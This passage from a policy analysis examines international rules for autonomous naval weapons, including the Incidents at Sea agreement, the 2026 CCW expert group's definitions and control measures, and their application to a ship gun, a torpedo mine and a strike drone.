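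Physical limits are easier to monitor. Before the United States entered the First World War, President Woodrow Wilson wanted to arm merchant ships with guns only at the stern, so that they could shoot at a pursuer but not start a fight. A limit on the reach of automatic weapons, or a requirement to mount them on crewed ships, would likewise depend on things a rival can photograph. Of the five features of localised defence, area is therefore the best basis for an international rule, while purpose is the worst and supervision is not much better.

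### Rules for encounters at sea

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea agreement, which required their warships to avoid collisions and not to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at passing ships. It made dangerous encounters fewer and less serious but did not end them. In 1988, for example, Soviet warships bumped two American ones in the Black Sea. The agreement gives uncrewed craft less protection. Shugart (2024), in *Uncrewed but Confident*, notes that when a Russian fighter brought down an American drone over the Black Sea in March 2023, its manoeuvres would have violated the agreement if the drone had had a crew.

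Other rules fit no better. According to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, some require precautions that an uncrewed vessel cannot take, such as posting a lookout, and others cover only craft with crews. Shugart would build on the existing agreements with these additions:

- radio frequencies on which crewed ships can reach uncrewed ones;
- a standard signal that an operator has lost control of a vessel;
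- a promise not to blind uncrewed craft's navigation sensors;
- zones that armed uncrewed systems stay out of;
- a ban on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed craft.

Either side could suspend everything except the nuclear ban. That makes the package easier to sign, but the rules could be suspended in the kind of crisis they are meant for. Experts who played through a South China Sea crisis in an exercise by CNAS and the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, still thought the United States and its allies should adopt such rules even if China refused. Shugart supports this because American vessels would probably follow similar rules anyway, and because it is safer for one side to be predictable than for neither to be. China may be hard to persuade because it tends to see verification as an advantage for the stronger party and wants trust to come first.

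Navies could also announce the distance at which they may treat an approaching craft as a threat. In May 2020 the US Navy's Middle East command warned that it might treat armed vessels within 100 metres of its ships as a threat. A boat at 40 knots covers that distance in five seconds, which is too little time for an operator to make a considered judgement. Allowing two minutes would require a warning distance of about 2.5 kilometres for such a boat and 6 kilometres for a drone flying at 50 metres per second. Other vessels could easily keep that far away in the open ocean, but each shipping lane in the Strait of Hormuz is about 3.7 kilometres wide, so a warship sailing down the middle with a 2.5-kilometre zone around it would close the lane to all other traffic.

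## How the rules drafted in 2026 would treat a ship gun, a mine and a strike drone

Agreements on encounters at sea regulate how crews behave near one another, but not which weapons may fire without a person's order. Governments have come closest to common rules on such weapons in Geneva, where the CCW's expert group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. The Italian Foreign Ministry (2026) described the outcome as an agreement among all 128 member states on the basic elements for defining lethal autonomous weapons and their use. The expert group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told a United Nations meeting the following week that the group had spent 30 days of formal meetings on the subject over three years. The elements are not binding, and the group deliberately left open the legal nature of a possible "instrument" based on them.

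Negotiators explained much of the wording orally. The UN's transcripts of those sessions come from speech-recognition software and are not official records, so they may differ slightly from what was said.

### A definition based on capability

The December 2025 draft by the CCW expert group (GGE on LAWS) defined a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A system stays in the category even if it is used only to damage objects, so a ship's gun that shoots down missiles and never kills anyone would still count as "lethal".

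Shortly before the adoption, In den Bosch said for the record that the words "is capable of" in the September version apply to the whole definition, including the manner of engagement, according to the United Nations transcript. The purpose a system was built for and its primary function do not matter, and the group had considered but not adopted proposals framed in those terms. On this reading, a Phalanx gun in manual mode remains an autonomous weapon, because its crew could switch it to automatic. So does a Super aEgis II sentry gun whose owner has chosen to require a password before it fires.

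In den Bosch did not name the governments behind the rejected proposals. India had earlier asked to leave out uncrewed vehicles and supervised weapons already in service, but that does not show India wrote them. Governments were still arguing about the definition in the final week. In August, the ICRC (2026) urged the group not to weaken or narrow it. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a separate set of suggestions from the chair on the definition paragraph, dated 31 August, the first day of the last session.

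States can apparently still exclude some weapons later, as under the December draft, since Türkiye said in September that the adopted paragraph leaves future understandings open. The CCW already has a precedent for excluding naval mines, since its 1996 protocol on landmines does not apply to anti-ship mines at sea.

The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen themselves, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a category and the system determines which objects in it to engage, the system still meets the definition. This implies that a weapon limited to a group its users have chosen falls outside the definition, much as the Pentagon classes a missile fired at one particular flotilla as semi-autonomous.

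The two explanations are hard to combine. Suppose a navy sends a drone after a flotilla that has since scattered, a case that is also hard to classify under the Pentagon's definition. The drone seems to fall outside the draft definition because its users chose the group. But it could also hunt any frigate in the area, so it falls inside if capability governs the whole definition. The capability reading seems better, because otherwise a navy could exempt a searching weapon from the rules by describing its targets as a formation.

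### From the December draft to the September report

The December draft prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited", as international humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. It also listed five measures that states "should" take to ensure human judgement and control:

- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations;
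- limit the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements the weapon can undertake autonomously;
- prevent the system from significantly modifying its own mission;
- make sure that someone can deactivate it in time, or that it destroys or disables itself;
- confine it to a defined perimeter and to "military objects".

These measures rested on limits similar to those in the ICRC's proposals but were weaker, because they were recommendations and contained no figures. Some participants thought the draft had lost too much. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports complaints in January that language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing. According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, Belgium warned in March against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree".

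The ICRC pointed out that by July the draft did not restrict targets to military objectives by nature, which suggests that the December clause on military objects had been removed or had become too weak to do so. On 3 September, In den Bosch removed a paragraph that some delegations rejected because it used "shall", which they associated with treaties. According to the UN transcript, he did not want to replace it with "should" because that might dilute existing obligations. Austria regretted the deletion and said the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing. It appears to be the December clause under which states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law.

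Delegations also seem to have disputed the limits on area, duration and number of engagements. In den Bosch split one of the control measures in two because some delegations thought its main point was in its opening words, and he kept the rest because many others considered it essential. He did not say what the measure covered. His description fits the December clause on limits, which opens with a general duty to anticipate and control the weapon's effects and then lists the four limits, but it would also fit the clause on the chain of command.

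Austria said afterwards that a few delegations had introduced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. The later changes mostly weakened the text, so a weapon that satisfies the December clauses would very probably satisfy the adopted ones, and a weapon that fails the December clauses might now pass.

### The clauses applied to the three weapons

The table applies the December clauses to a Phalanx gun in automatic mode, a torpedo mine like CAPTOR, and a drone that searches a 50-by-50-kilometre square for warships.

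| Clause | Phalanx gun | Torpedo mine | Searching drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the definition | Yes, even in manual mode | Yes, unless states later exclude mines | Yes, though a navy could dispute it if it chose a specific formation |
| Effects anticipated and limited | Usually; stray shells are the main doubt | Kind of target known, date of attack unknown | Depends on the traffic in the area |
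| Types of target | Whatever fits the speed limits, possibly including jets | Submarines of any navy | Whatever the profile describes |
| Duration | Until the crew switches it off | Up to months | Six hours |
| Geographical scope | About 1.5 km around a moving ship | About 1 km, plus the torpedo's run | 2,500 km² |
| Number of engagements | About ten per drum | One | One |
| No significant change to its own mission | Passes, since its rules are fixed | Passes, since its settings are fixed | Depends on the software |
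| Deactivation | Operator's switch | Only by disabling itself | Radio link or self-destruction |
| Defined perimeter, military objects | Passes against missiles, unclear against boats | Passes against submarines | Passes against warships |

**The gun** would face few restrictions, partly because the clauses contain no figures. Running it in automatic mode in a shipping lane for ninety days would breach the ICRC's limits but none of the limits stated here. The broad definition would also have little effect on an ordinary day, when the gun is in manual mode and can undertake no engagements "autonomously".

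The ship gun's perimeter is less clear. It has a definite boundary at any moment, but it moves with the ship, so a fishing crew cannot know whether they will be inside it tomorrow. The clause on military objects raises another problem when the gun can fire at boats. The settled legal term, "military objective", includes a civilian boat that gunmen are using to attack, but the December draft used "military objects" without defining it. If the phrase means objects that are military in character, the ship's crew would have to approve each shot at such a boat.

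A navy that wanted to keep its guns out of the category altogether might focus on the word "identify". If "identify" means recognising an object, Phalanx falls outside the definition, because it checks only how a radar target moves. A contact mine is even more clearly outside it. If the word means matching sensor data to a profile, the definition covers Phalanx and perhaps the contact mine too. The narrow reading would exempt the crudest weapons and regulate more discriminating ones, so supporters of regulation can hardly have intended it.

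**The torpedo mine** matches a submarine's sound, so it fits the definition more easily than a contact mine. The navy specifies a class of targets, and the mine determines which submarine to attack. A navy that laid mines against one group of submarines might claim to have chosen a specific group, but a mine that cannot tell those submarines from others could attack the others too.

Nobody can call off a mine like CAPTOR, but because the deactivation clause uses the words "and/or", it also allows a weapon that disables itself, and it sets no deadline for this. The 1996 landmine protocol defines self-deactivation to include the irreversible exhaustion of a component such as a battery. By that definition, a mine whose battery runs down after six months complies, although it would probably not satisfy the ICRC.

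Governments have already agreed on figures in the same protocol. No more than 10 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. With a backup that deactivates them, no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. If this standard applied to a field of 100 torpedo mines, at most about ten could be live after a month and very probably none after four. The December draft would allow all 100 to stay live until their batteries died.

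A minefield also makes the limit on engagements ambiguous, because the draft refers both to the scale of "the operation" and to what the systems can do. Each mine can attack once, but a field of 100 can attack 100 times. The same question arises when a navy launches 100 single-use drones. Counting by operation makes more sense, since a limit on each weapon would treat one drone and a swarm alike.

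**The drone** satisfies more of the clauses than its reputation suggests. It attacks once, runs out of fuel after six hours and looks only for warships. A square of 2,500 square kilometres also counts as a "defined perimeter", because the clause requires a boundary but does not limit the area.

The most important test is the prohibition on effects that the user cannot anticipate and limit. It appears to have survived. In August the ICRC singled out one paragraph as a prohibition to preserve, and Türkiye lists that paragraph among those in the September text that use "must". But the December version refers back to what existing law requires, so it does little to resolve disagreements between governments that interpret that law differently. Most commanders could comply in a remote ocean, but complying in a busy strait would be difficult however the law is interpreted.

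### Türkiye and self-protection

Türkiye's reservation of 4 September to paragraph 36D treats pre-authorised self-protection as permitted, an exception that the chair had kept out of the definition. The exception also covers navigation. Paragraph 36D seems to have replaced the December clause against systems that modify their own missions.

Navigation is uncontroversial, because a drone that flies around a storm has not changed what it may attack. Self-protection, however, can add targets. A navy might authorise an armed uncrewed boat to search for one class of frigate and also to protect itself. If the boat fires at an approaching helicopter, Türkiye could say that it stayed within its mission, although nobody had listed helicopters as targets. The limit on types of target would then cover only the boat's planned attacks. The same reading could apply to a mine designed to explode when a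 diver tries to disarm it.

This reading makes purpose matter again under the rules, and it has the same weakness as the Pentagon's 2023 exemption for uncrewed vehicles, since there may be no crew to save. The chair agreed to record Türkiye's statement, and no other delegation spoke on it before the meeting paused. Türkiye's understanding does not determine what the paragraph means for other states, but it indicates how a state with a large drone industry intends to read it.

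### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The expert group recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference endorse the elements and agree on the group's future work. Many governments wanted treaty negotiations next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). In October, a group of seven countries called for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027, Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the committee responsible, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. His schedule would still have given negotiators as many days in two years as the expert group had used in three.

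On 29 October, 163 states voted in a committee of the UN General Assembly for a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, and nine states abstained. Support for a binding treaty was narrower. During the conference, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though JURIST describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. The vague word "instrument" in the resolution probably explains much of the gap.

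The conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on Saturday 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a detailed account of the last days, including how the proposed task changed.

| Time | Task under discussion |
|---|---|
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" |
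| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | A "protocol", then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its delegation was said to lack instructions to accept any negotiations. Løvold reports that the United States had also worked to weaken the text. Much of this happened in private, and Løvold favours a treaty, so the account of each side's motives should be treated with more caution than the sequence of drafts.

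For these three weapons, dropping the words "prohibitions and restrictions" probably matters more than dropping "negotiate". The gun would be lawful under almost any version of the rules, but a binding instrument could have set a maximum lifetime for mines or a maximum search area for drones. An instrument that only clarifies existing law would leave both limits to each navy's judgement.

The expert group now has a mandate to draft provisions in 2027 and 2028. It will then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. JURIST reported that the Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended the compromise as a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

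Stop Killer Robots (2026) had pointed in August to another procedure, a proposal under Article 8 of the convention. That article lets a majority of members call a conference on a new protocol, so a single state could not prevent talks from starting. But the conference would have to adopt the protocol in the same way as the convention, which governments adopted by consensus in 1980, so a single state might still block the result. Supporters could instead negotiate outside the CCW, as states did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Such a treaty would avoid the veto but would probably not bind the United States or Russia.

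Because the CCW decides by consensus, every member has leverage over the definition as well as the rules. A member that wants to keep its mines outside the instrument, or to let its uncrewed boats fire in self-protection, can make that a condition of its agreement in 2028.
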